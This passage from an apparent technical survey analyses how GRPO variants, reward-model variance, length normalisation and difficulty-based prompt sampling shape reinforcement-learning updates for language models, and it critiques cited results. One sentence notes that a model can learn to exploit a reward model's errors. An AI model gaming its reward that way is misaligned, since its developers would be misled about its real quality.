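Dividing by the standard deviation then hides how far apart the totals are. Liu and colleagues give an example with two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. Whether the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using G − 1 in the standard deviation). Their method, GDPO, standardizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then standardizes the sums over the whole batch. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41, twice the advantages for totals of 0 and 1, so a prompt on which one answer scores higher on both rewards gets more weight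 in training.

Within a group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation preserves the order and relative spacing of the reward totals. It removes only the overall size of the differences, which determines how much weight the prompt gets relative to others. Liu and colleagues describe GRPO's behavior as a collapse of the training signal and count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, but that count exaggerates how much of the signal is lost.

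They also say that GDPO recovers a signal when the totals tie, but with equal weights it doesn't do so in their example, where three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The first reward gives advantages of +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15, and the second gives exactly the opposite, so the advantages sum to zero for every rollout. This always happens when two equally weighted rewards tie, because their sum can be constant only if one falls by as much as the other rises. With equal weights, GDPO can break a tie only if there are three or more rewards.

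Separate standardization changes how much each reward counts within a group. If one of eight answers is correct and four are within the length limit, a simple sum makes being correct and being short worth one point each. GDPO makes being correct worth 3.0 and being short worth 2.0, because fewer answers are correct. Rare failures also count for more, so if seven of eight answers are short, the single long one gets an especially large penalty.

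GDPO can also fix the problem with tiny length terms, because it applies the developer's weights after standardizing. In the group with eight correct answers, a length term with a weight of 0.01 produces advantages of ±0.01 instead of ±1. Standardizing over the batch rescales all advantages together, so these remain a hundredth the size of those in a group where half the answers are correct.

The clearest test is on tool calling, where a model must write correctly formed requests to outside software. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues trained with groups of four and averaged five runs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they report:

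| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

On the 3-billion-parameter version, GDPO's lead over GRPO was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The 0% stands out because removing the division is the usual remedy for GRPO's difficulty bias. Liu and colleagues attribute it to instability, but the difference in reward scales may be a more specific explanation. Without the division, a group whose responses differ only in format has far smaller advantages than one whose correctness scores range from −3 to 3, so format may have had too little influence on the shared parameters. GRPO's division brings the advantages in both groups to a similar scale. The same imbalance may explain part of GDPO's lead, because GDPO standardizes each reward separately,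 which puts both rewards on the same scale. A GRPO run with the correctness reward rescaled to between 0 and 1 would help separate the effect of reward scale from the other effects.

On mathematics, the smallest model's AIME accuracy stayed at about its starting level with GDPO (29.4%) but fell to 23.1% with GRPO. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% accuracy with GDPO and 53.3% with GRPO. With GDPO, 12.3% of its answers were too long, compared with 29.2% with GRPO.

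For programming tasks, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed and gave a length reward only to programs that passed them all. GDPO raised the average share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks. When the researchers added a third reward for running without errors, GDPO passed about the same share of tests as the other method and produced fewer errors. These figures don't show whether partial credit led to more complete solutions, because a program that passes nine of ten tests still counts as 0.9 in the average.

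Other developers have since used GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that answers questions with a search engine, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train one that rewrites requests for image generators.

### Learned reward models

A learned reward model gives nearly every answer a slightly different score, so exact ties are rare and what matters is how far apart the scores are. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could rank every pair correctly and still score all the likely answers within a hundredth of a point of each other.

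Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward model produces low reward variance. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound also applies to the true reward that the model stands in for, since the answers can't improve while the parameters hardly move. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective small, so the gradient can't recover quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

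A second theorem, for a simplified model with one parameter per answer, shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. If the reward model instead ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but gives a single good answer a very high score, training raises the true reward in a time inversely proportional to that answer's initial probability.

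To test this, Razin and colleagues let an existing reward model, ArmoRM, play the part of human preferences. They trained five reward models on its judgments, with different proportions of answers written by the language model they were about to train, Pythia-2.8B. They also built a compressed version of ArmoRM that keeps its rankings but separates answers less. After normalizing all the rewards to a common scale, they measured:

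| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

They then trained Pythia with RLOO. The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models even raised the true reward more than ArmoRM itself did, although ArmoRM defined the true reward. Across the reward models, the rise in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow,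 so the negative value is weak evidence about reward models in general.

The reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and can then fall, as the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

With a mean-only baseline, a prompt has more influence on training if the reward model gives its answers widely different scores, regardless of how hard the prompt is for a person. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of those scores, which removes this difference in influence but enlarges the reward model's errors when the answers differ little in quality.

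In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues also multiplied all rewards by a constant, and the trends didn't change. This doesn't show whether GRPO's division would help, because scaling every reward equally keeps the balance between prompts the same.

The variance also depends on the language model, because it measures how far apart the rewards are for the answers that model is likely to give. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the reward model that raised the true reward most differed between language models. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the highest variance for every language model and the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward.

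## Which of a prompt's sampled answers drive the update?

A prompt weight multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number, so it changes how much the group counts in the batch but not which of its answers gain or lose the most. That depends on how the formula balances correct answers against wrong ones and on which correct answers are sampled. If the loss divides by length, it also depends on each answer's length.

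### Positive and negative mass

Decugis and colleagues split a group's update into two parts. The positive mass, m₊, is the total advantage of the correct answers divided by G, and the negative mass, m₋, is the total penalty on the wrong answers divided by G. With S₊ and S₋ again standing for the average gradients of log-probability over the correct and wrong answers, the update is

m₊ · S₊ − m₋ · S₋

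In a group with two correct answers out of eight, the masses are:

| Method | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Positive mass | Negative mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| REINFORCE, rewards 1 and 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, rewards 1 and −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| AsymGRPO, δ = 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

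A formula that subtracts the group mean and then rescales the whole group always gives right and wrong answers equal masses, so GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL are all balanced. For their experiments, Decugis and colleagues built a variant called AsymGRPO, which divides Dr. GRPO's advantages for wrong answers by a constant δ. A δ below 1 favors suppressing failures, and a δ above 1 favors reinforcing successes.

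The two REINFORCE rows look very different, yet they have the same expected update apart from a factor of two. In expectation, pushing correct answers up and pushing wrong ones down both move the model along ∇p, as the derivation of the prompt weight showed. In large groups the expected update is

(m₊/p + m₋/(1 − p)) · ∇p

and the bracket is just another prompt weight. For AsymGRPO it equals 1 − p + p/δ. With δ = 0.5 this is 1 + p, so doubling the penalty on failures gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.95 almost twice the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.05.

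This formula links the balance of signs and the emphasis on difficulty, which Decugis and colleagues treat as independent choices. With the prompt weights held fixed, the sign balance could matter only through clipping, rollouts from an outdated model, or the noise of finite groups. All three were present in their runs, which generated answers while the parameters were changing and used PPO's clipping.

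### What happens when one side dominates?

They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and CWM 32B, a code model, on about 25,000 competitive programming problems with rewards of 0 and 1. They had first trained the Qwen model on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The average solve rate at the start was about 0.3 for the smaller model and, after they removed easy problems, about 0.5 for the larger one. To compare entropy fairly, they adjusted the learning rate for each method so that large advantages didn't lead to bigger updates.

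Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions for the next token are. Decugis and colleagues found that entropy fell fastest when the update favored correct solutions. Their explanation is that correct solutions resemble each other, so reinforcing them concentrates probability on a narrow set, while suppressing a wrong solution spreads its probability over everything else.

The paper's formula for this is unconvincing. It includes a term proportional to m₊ − m₋ that, as printed, makes entropy rise when successes dominate, which is the opposite of the paper's claim. No such term should appear anyway, because adding a constant to every advantage leaves the expected update unchanged. The measured entropies are better evidence, although the tables of test results include no run with δ above 1. Entropy is also a poor proxy for having many ways to solve a problem. Across the methods compared,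 it correlated with neither pass@100 nor learning speed.

Favoring failures kept entropy high and raised accuracy quickly at first, but training later narrowed in a different way. Decugis and colleagues subtracted the starting weights from the trained weights and examined the difference in the output head, the network's last matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A rank-one change to this matrix depends on a single feature of the internal state and shifts all the token scores in one fixed pattern.

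After 500 steps, more than 90% of the change in the output head was rank one under both GRPO and AsymGRPO. (The share is the square of the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the squares.) By the end of training, the methods had separated:

| Run | Share of the total weight change in the output head | Rank-one share of the head's change |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mean-only GRPO | under 10% | 62% |
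| 7B, AsymGRPO, δ = 0.3 | about 97% | about 78% |
| 32B, mean-only GRPO | 0.7% | 2% |
| 32B, AsymGRPO, δ = 0.8 | 4% | 46% |

In the failure-favoring runs, the dominant pattern lowered the scores of more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, including Chinese, Russian and Thai text and words that don't occur in code. The model had mostly learned to stop writing things that aren't code. Decugis and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers being more varied than correct ones. After they removed the direction that all answers share, the internal states of correct answers were roughly two to four times as similar to each other as those of wrong answers. Adding up many dissimilar failures cancels almost everything except what they have in common.

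Another experiment tested whether the gains depended on the last layers. Periodically resetting the last four layers toward their starting weights returned AsymGRPO's accuracy to its starting level but helped GRPO.

It is less clear that the narrowing does harm. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, the 7B model with δ = 0.5 had a pass@100 of 60.5%, compared with 62.5% for GRPO, and a single-answer accuracy of 35.7%, compared with 37.4%. On AIME 2024, which tests mathematics the model had not trained on, its pass@100 was also lower than GRPO's (79.2% against 81.4%), but its single-answer accuracy was higher (43.1% against 37.9%). Neither AIME difference is strong evidence of a real effect, because the competition has only 30 problems and the accuracy figures have standard deviations of about five points.

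Results from Decugis and colleagues' own method, FADE, give further reason to doubt that rank-one updates damage generalization as much as they suggest. FADE starts with balanced masses and amplifies the penalty on failures once entropy drops below a target, so a higher target means more failure bias. (It also changes the emphasis on hard prompts during the run.) Raising the target from 0.5 to 1.3 increased the rank-one share from 54% to 91%, yet the run with the higher target did better on AIME 2025, with a single-answer accuracy of 31.3% against 27.8% and a pass@100 of 70.7% against 67.5%.

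None of these comparisons held prompt weights fixed. Dividing each group's advantages by 1 + k/G in the δ = 0.5 run would have removed most of the shift toward easy prompts without changing the balance between positive and negative advantages. Some of the difference between AsymGRPO and GRPO may therefore come from the change in prompt weights rather than from how answers to the same prompt were weighted.

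### How do rare correct answers lose probability?

Many problems have several correct solutions, and the model usually produces some of them much more often than others. Training can make the model more accurate but also cause it to stop producing the rarer ones.

Suppose the model has only three possible answers to a prompt and a separate score for each, which a softmax turns into probabilities. A common correct answer has a probability of 75%, a rare correct one 5% and a wrong one 20%. The table shows the probabilities after a single update with a learning rate of 1 and only the group mean subtracted:

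| Group | Common correct | Rare correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 75.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 6 common, 0 rare, 2 wrong | 80.7% | 4.5% | 14.8% |
| 5 common, 1 rare, 2 wrong | 80.1% | 4.7% | 15.2% |
| Infinitely large group | 79.8% | 4.6% | 15.6% |

In every case, the pass rate rises and the rare answer becomes less likely. When the group doesn't include the rare answer, its score stays the same while the common answer's score rises, so the rare answer's probability falls. Its probability also falls when the group includes it once, because the common answer appears five times and its score rises five times as much.

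The rare answer's probability falls most on prompts the model already solves often. If the common answer starts at 45% and the wrong one at 50%, a group with four samples of each lowers the rare answer's probability only from 5.0% to 4.9%.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, concentrate on the groups that miss the rare answers. Let τ be the total probability of some set of rare correct answers. All G rollouts miss that set with probability (1 − τ)^G. Some of those groups are silent, because every rollout is a common correct answer or every rollout is wrong. Subtracting them leaves the probability that a group changes the model without containing any of the rare answers:

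(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5, this gives:

| Group size G | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.05 | 45% | 71% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| τ = 0.005 | 50% | 86% | 95% | 92% | 85% | 73% |

Very small groups often produce no update, so they do little harm, and very large groups usually include the rare answers. The risk of updating without the rare answers is highest at intermediate sizes, which are about the sizes developers commonly use.

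Plyusov and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of the correct answers lost nearly all their probability to a few others. Only groups of 131,072, larger than the number of possible answers, preserved almost all of the correct answers.

Large groups protected rare answers so well there partly because nearly all of the correct answers started out equally likely. In the three-answer example, where one correct answer is 15 times as likely as the other, even an infinitely large group doesn't stop the rare one from becoming less likely. With exact gradients, a correct answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the common one's lead keeps growing. This happens within a single prompt, whatever weight the prompt has.

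### F-GRPO

F-GRPO multiplies every GRPO advantage in a group by

(1 − k/G)^γ

where k is the number of correct rollouts and γ is usually 0.5 or 1. With γ = 0.5, a group with six correct answers out of eight gets half its normal advantages, and one with a single correct answer keeps 94% of them.

F-GRPO applies the same factor to every answer in a group, so it weights prompts and does not favor a rare correct answer over a common one. In large groups, γ = 0.5 turns GRPO's weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) into 1/√p, and γ = 1 gives √((1 − p)/p), the rule used earlier as an example of choosing the objective first. In the three-answer example, the factor would halve the step, which roughly halves both the rare answer's loss of probability and the gain in the pass rate. It helps by taking smaller steps on the prompts where rare correct answers would lose the most probability.

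Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 39,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Single-answer accuracy | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
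| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 8 | 37.2% | 72.0% |

Under GRPO, pass@256 (the chance of solving a problem within 256 tries) falls and then recovers as groups grow. This fits the analysis, although the formula can't predict the group size at which pass@256 is lowest. With eight rollouts per group, GRPO left pass@256 lower than it was before training. F-GRPO brought it back to the starting level and roughly matched a GRPO run that used four times as many rollouts.

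Lowering the learning rate achieves most of this recovery without the new weight. F-GRPO shrinks the advantages overall, so Plyusov and colleagues also ran GRPO with a learning rate reduced by the same average amount. This raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.2%, or five of the six points that F-GRPO gained. The weight made more difference on three benchmarks outside mathematics, where pass@256 was 55.9% with GRPO, 57.9% with the lower learning rate and 63.3% with F-GRPO.

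The results carry over to other settings. Plyusov and colleagues added the factor to GRPO and two related algorithms and tested each on three models. Pass@256 on mathematics rose in all nine combinations, by 3.9 points on average. Single-answer accuracy never fell, but that is weaker evidence because they tried three values of γ and chose among them by accuracy on the same benchmarks.

A maze experiment shows that F-GRPO can improve results by rebalancing the prompts, without protecting rare solutions. Each maze had only one accepted path, so a prompt had no rare alternatives to lose. With eight rollouts and γ = 0.5, F-GRPO still raised pass@256 from 73.4% to 84.0%. Better scores after many tries therefore don't show that the model kept more solutions to each problem.

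More direct evidence comes from 97 mathematics prompts for which the original model had produced at least 100 different correct answers. For each prompt, Plyusov and colleagues measured the five least likely correct answers' share of the total probability of all the correct answers collected. This share was higher after F-GRPO than after GRPO on 77 of the 97 prompts. F-GRPO seems to slow the concentration on common answers, but the comparison used GRPO at its normal learning rate, so F-GRPO's smaller steps could explain part of the difference.

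A method has to give correct answers different advantages to change the balance between them. Differential smoothing, which modifies the rewards of correct and wrong answers individually, reached a pass@256 of 73.8% in the same setup. Its single-answer accuracy was 37.7%, about one percentage point below F-GRPO's.

### Dividing by the length of an answer

GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group, so a token's weight in the update depends on the length of its answer.

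Suppose two wrong answers to the same prompt both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives each token a multiplier of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. The model therefore learns to avoid the short answer ten times as strongly per token. Among correct answers, short ones get more reinforcement per token.

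Dividing by answer length changes the objective, so larger groups don't average the effect away. If R is the reward, b the baseline and T the length of an answer, training follows the gradient of the expected value of (R − b)/T, with b held fixed. A wrong answer, with R = 0, then has an effective reward of −b/T. With a baseline of 0.25, that is −0.0025 for a 100-token wrong answer and −0.00025 for a 1,000-token one, so the objective favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones.

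There are two common ways to avoid this:

- **A constant divisor.** Dr. GRPO drops the division by each answer's own length. Decugis and colleagues similarly divide by a fixed token budget, which allows 8,192 tokens per answer for the 7B model. Both wrong answers then have a multiplier of about −0.00012 on every token.
- **An average over all tokens.** Plyusov and colleagues follow DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, and divide by the total number of tokens in the batch. If the batch held only these two answers, every token would have a multiplier of −1/1,100, or about −0.0009.

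In both cases the long answer has ten times the total penalty of the short one, because it has ten times as many tokens. This doesn't create an opposite preference for short mistakes, because the plain policy gradient also puts an equal multiplier on every token. The drawback is noise. If the token gradients had equal magnitude and were at right angles to each other, the long answer's contribution to the update would be about 3.2 times the size of the short one's. With division by length, it would be about 0.32 times the size.

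The token average divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, so the same answer has less effect on the update when it shares a batch with long answers.

Dividing by each answer's length also affects the balance between prompts. If all the answers to one prompt are ten times as long as those to another, each of their tokens gets a tenth of the weight in the update, so prompts that need long reasoning (often the hard ones) lose influence. A larger prompt weight could make up for that, but it would not change the relative weights of answers to the same prompt. Each token of a 100-token wrong answer would still get ten times the penalty of each token of a 1,000-token one.

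## What does choosing prompts by difficulty add?

In the training loop described so far, every prompt has the same chance of entering a batch. Many developers instead choose prompts by how often the current model solves them. This can save a lot of computing time, but it also changes how much each prompt affects training, on top of the weight the advantage formula already gives it.

### Sampling more often or weighting more heavily

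Suppose training draws prompt x with probability q(x). Each draw contributes w(p) ∇p on average, where w(p) is the prompt weight from the advantage formula. The expected update is then

Σ q(x) · w(p(x)) · ∇p(x), summed over the training prompts

Only the product of q and w matters, so drawing a prompt twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its advantages.

A developer who adjusts both the objective and how prompts are sampled can easily count difficulty twice. Under the log objective, a hard prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 has 10 times the weight of a medium prompt with a pass rate of 0.5. If training also draws prompts in proportion to their failure rate, 1 − p, the ratio rises to 19. Double counting can also favor medium prompts. Under Dr. GRPO, the medium prompt's update in the one-parameter model is already 5.3 times as large as the hard prompt's. Drawing prompts in proportion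 to p(1 − p) gives the medium prompt 28 times the hard prompt's total influence.

The two effects can also cancel, as sampling and standardization do in IS-GRPO.

Sampling a prompt more often and weighting it more heavily differ in noise and compute. If the noise in one group's update has variance v, doubling the advantages raises it to 4v, while adding the updates from two independent groups raises it to only 2v. The second group requires another G rollouts, but it also gives the prompt another chance of a mixed group, which extra weight can't do. At a pass rate of 0.05 with groups of eight, the second group raises the chance of at least one mixed group from 34% to 56%.

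### Filtering after sampling

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards silent groups after the verifier has scored them and draws other prompts until the batch is full. A drawn prompt enters the batch only if its group is mixed, which happens with probability m(p). Silent groups contribute nothing to the update, so a mixed group contributes w(p) ∇p / m(p) on average. Multiplying this by m(p) gives an average contribution of w(p) ∇p per drawn prompt, the same as without dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling therefore fills the batch with informative groups without changing the prompts' relative weights.

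Resampling the same prompt until its group is mixed has a different effect, because the prompt always enters the batch and its weight becomes w(p)/m(p). For very hard prompts, m(p) is roughly G × p, so a mean-only baseline gives them a weight proportional to 1/p, like the log objective. Very easy prompts get a weight proportional to 1/(1 − p). The number of rollouts needed grows in the same way. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 needs about 13 groups of eight, or just over 100 rollouts, to produce one mixed group. Limiting each prompt to T attempts also caps the extra weight at a factor of T.

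Other filters keep only groups within a chosen range of success rates. The table shows the weight of a prompt relative to one with a pass rate of 0.5, when the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, with no further scaling. Groups have eight rollouts, except in the last row, where they have 16.

| Rule | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace silent groups with other prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
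| Resample the same prompt until mixed | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Keep mixed groups with at most half correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| Keep groups with 5 to 11 of 16 correct | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.004 |

The last rule nearly removes hard prompts from training until the model gets better at them. Bae and colleagues tested it along with several others. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,100 worked solutions, then ran GRPO on mathematics problems with 16 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

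| Success rate of the groups kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All groups | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 28.1% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9% |
| Six one-sided filters | 23.8% to 25.9% |

(For the second row, the paper prints an average of 27.3%, but its five scores average 28.1%.)

One reason for caution is that the one-sided filter that drops only the groups with no correct answer scored 24.9%, below plain GRPO. With rewards of 0 and 1, those groups contribute nothing, so replacing them should not hurt. Either runs differ by a point or two by chance, or the extra rewards for format and language mattered, since those can still vary when every answer is wrong. The gains from the narrower bands are larger than a point or two and appear at several neighboring settings. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.3 to 0.7 band scored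 41.8%, compared with 39.6% for plain GRPO and 39.9% for removing only the all-right and all-wrong groups.

The narrowest band passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates, but it discarded so many groups that training took longer overall. Bae and colleagues also found that the model's success rate on the selected prompts stayed at about one half during training, while the prompts became harder and harder for the model as it was before training. The filter therefore produced an easy-to-hard order without anyone sorting the data.

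A stricter rule on the easy side has helped one training method and not another. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, replace advantages with a contrastive objective, which raises the likelihood of the best answers in a group relative to the others. They trained Qwen3-4B with groups of eight and kept only mixed groups in which at least half the answers were wrong. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

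| Training method | Discard silent groups only | Also require at least half wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | 58.9% | 63.0% |
| DAPO | 61.8% | 61.5% |

About two thirds of ReNCE's gain comes from two AIME tests with 30 problems each. Zhang and Stratos report that without the stricter filter, ReNCE improved at first and then became unstable. They suggest that groups with few wrong answers offer too little contrast for their objective, so the result is stronger evidence about ReNCE than about easy prompts in general.

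The DAPO result is more informative about prompt weights, because the stricter filter changes them greatly and yet the average score barely moved. With groups of eight, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and rewards of 0 and 1, the filter raises the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 from 1.3 times that of a medium-difficulty prompt to 2.1 times. It cuts the weight of a prompt with a pass rate of 0.8 to about a seventh of the medium-difficulty prompt's.

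ReNCE's filter also counts the answers with the highest reward in the group, whether or not they are correct. A wrong answer in the required format earns 0.1, so a group with no correct answers can pass the filter.

### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Filtering after sampling spends time generating rollouts that are then discarded. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that, with groups of eight, generating rollouts took 104 seconds per training step with GRPO and 192 seconds with DAPO, which filters after sampling.

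SPEED reduces the waste by testing each prompt with a few rollouts first. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, describe a procedure that works like this with typical settings:

1. Draw a prompt and sample four rollouts.
2. Drop the prompt if all four are right or all four are wrong.
3. Sample 20 more rollouts for each remaining prompt.
4. Once there are enough prompts for a batch, update the model on all 24 rollouts of each.

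To use the hardware efficiently, the method generates the 20 extra rollouts for one batch and the four test rollouts for the next in a single request. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 uses fewer than five rollouts on average instead of 24.

Unlike dynamic sampling, this procedure changes the objective. At a pass rate of 0.05, 24 rollouts would give a mixed group 71% of the time, but only 19% of such prompts pass the test with four rollouts. Zhang and colleagues derive the weight this gives each prompt under RLOO, which otherwise weights all prompts equally. With four test rollouts and 20 more, the weight is 0.32 at a pass rate of 0.05 and 0.88 at 0.5, so the hard prompt counts a little over a third as much as the medium one. They point out that solving every prompt is still the best possible outcome under this objective, but, as with the advantage formulas, this helps little if the model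 can't solve them all.

Adding SPEED to RLOO cut the time Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed to reach 45% accuracy on a held-out set of mathematics problems from 13.5 hours to 3.6. Adding it to DAPO cut the time from 12.1 hours to 5.0. Across all the comparisons, training with SPEED was between 1.1 and 6.1 times as fast, and 3.3 times on average. These reported figures are provisional, because a note on the preprint from September 2025 says that an issue is under investigation and that results and conclusions may change.

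On their project page, Zhang and colleagues explain the preference for medium-difficulty prompts by the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the gradient's variance. For a very hard prompt, this ratio is at most roughly proportional to the number of rollouts times the pass rate, so the benefit per rollout shrinks as the pass rate falls. The argument is sound as an account of how precisely the gradient is estimated, but it treats a point of improvement as equally valuable on every prompt.

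Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization (DEPO) avoids even the test rollouts. A small text-reading network, BERT, predicts from the wording of a problem what share of the model's answers will be correct. For the first 100 steps, training runs as usual and the predictor learns from the results. After that, only prompts with a predicted success rate between 0.2 and 0.8 get rollouts, and the predictor keeps learning from them. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps and averaged five mathematics benchmarks:

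| Method | Average accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO's filter instead of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

DEPO got most of DAPO's improvement while using about as much compute as GRPO. The last row doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because DAPO also changes GRPO in other ways and no run made those changes without the filter. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO beat GRPO by 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 points on three training sets. The gain was smallest on the set where most problems already suited the model.

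The 0.2 to 0.8 band also excludes useful prompts. With groups of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 would produce a mixed group 57% of the time. The predictor learns only from prompts it accepts, so it gets no direct evidence when it wrongly rejects one.

*Goldilocks RL* also trains a second model to predict which questions suit the model being trained. MoPPS instead keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate, updates it whenever the model attempts the prompt, and draws from these distributions to choose the next prompts. This takes almost no compute, but because MoPPS doesn't use the prompt's text, it can only learn about a prompt from the model's attempts at it.

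Results from other groups also favor prompts of medium difficulty. In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues experimented on several models and datasets and found that prompts with a success rate of about 50% were the most sample-efficient. In *CurES*, Zeng (2026) reports gains over GRPO of 3.3 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.8 points on a 7-billion-parameter one.

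### Curricula that follow the model

Instead of judging each prompt separately, a curriculum can raise the difficulty of the whole batch as the model improves. AdaRFT, from Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, gives every problem a fixed difficulty score and keeps a moving target T. Each step trains on the problems whose scores are closest to the target, and then updates it:

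T ← T + η · tanh(α · (average reward − β))

Here β is the desired success rate, usually 0.5, η sets the size of the step, and α sets how sensitive the step is to the gap between the actual and desired success rates. With β at 0.5, the next problems are harder if the model solves more than half the batch and easier if it solves fewer. Shi and colleagues ran this with PPO, whose critic can produce non-zero advantages even when all answers to a prompt receive the same reward, so any benefit can't come only from avoiding such prompts.

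The AdaRFT paper reports that the method cut the number of training steps by up to half. That figure doesn't include the computation used to estimate each problem's difficulty. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, attempted each problem 128 times, which comes to 1.28 million answers for 10,000 problems. Using 64 attempts would have been nearly as good, since the resulting estimates were within 0.05 of the 128-attempt estimates more than 90% of the time.

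Shi and colleagues also suggest a cheaper substitute, asking GPT-4o to rate the difficulty. Its ratings correlated with the success rate at −0.32, and the difficulty levels published with the MATH dataset correlated at −0.34. Correlations of that size explain only about a tenth of the variation in success rate between problems, though the paper describes them as good agreement.

Self-Evolving Curriculum, or SEC, needs no score for individual problems. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, sort the problems into categories, such as levels of difficulty, and treat the choice of category as a multi-armed bandit. This is a standard problem in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. The algorithm keeps a value Q for each category, starting at zero:

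1. Pick a category with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), then a random problem from it, and repeat until the batch is full. A lower temperature τ favors the best categories more strongly.
2. Sample the rollouts, compute the advantages and update the model.
3. For each category in the batch, compute r, the average absolute value of the advantages.
4. Replace Q with α · r + (1 − α) · Q, so that recent results count most.

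With GRPO, rewards of 0 and 1, and large groups, the average absolute advantage at pass rate p is 2√(p(1 − p)). This is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.05, so SEC favors medium categories. In the one-parameter model, GRPO's own updates are already 2.3 times as large on prompts with a pass rate of 0.5 as on those with a pass rate of 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, SEC would also draw the medium prompts three times as often, for a combined factor of about seven.

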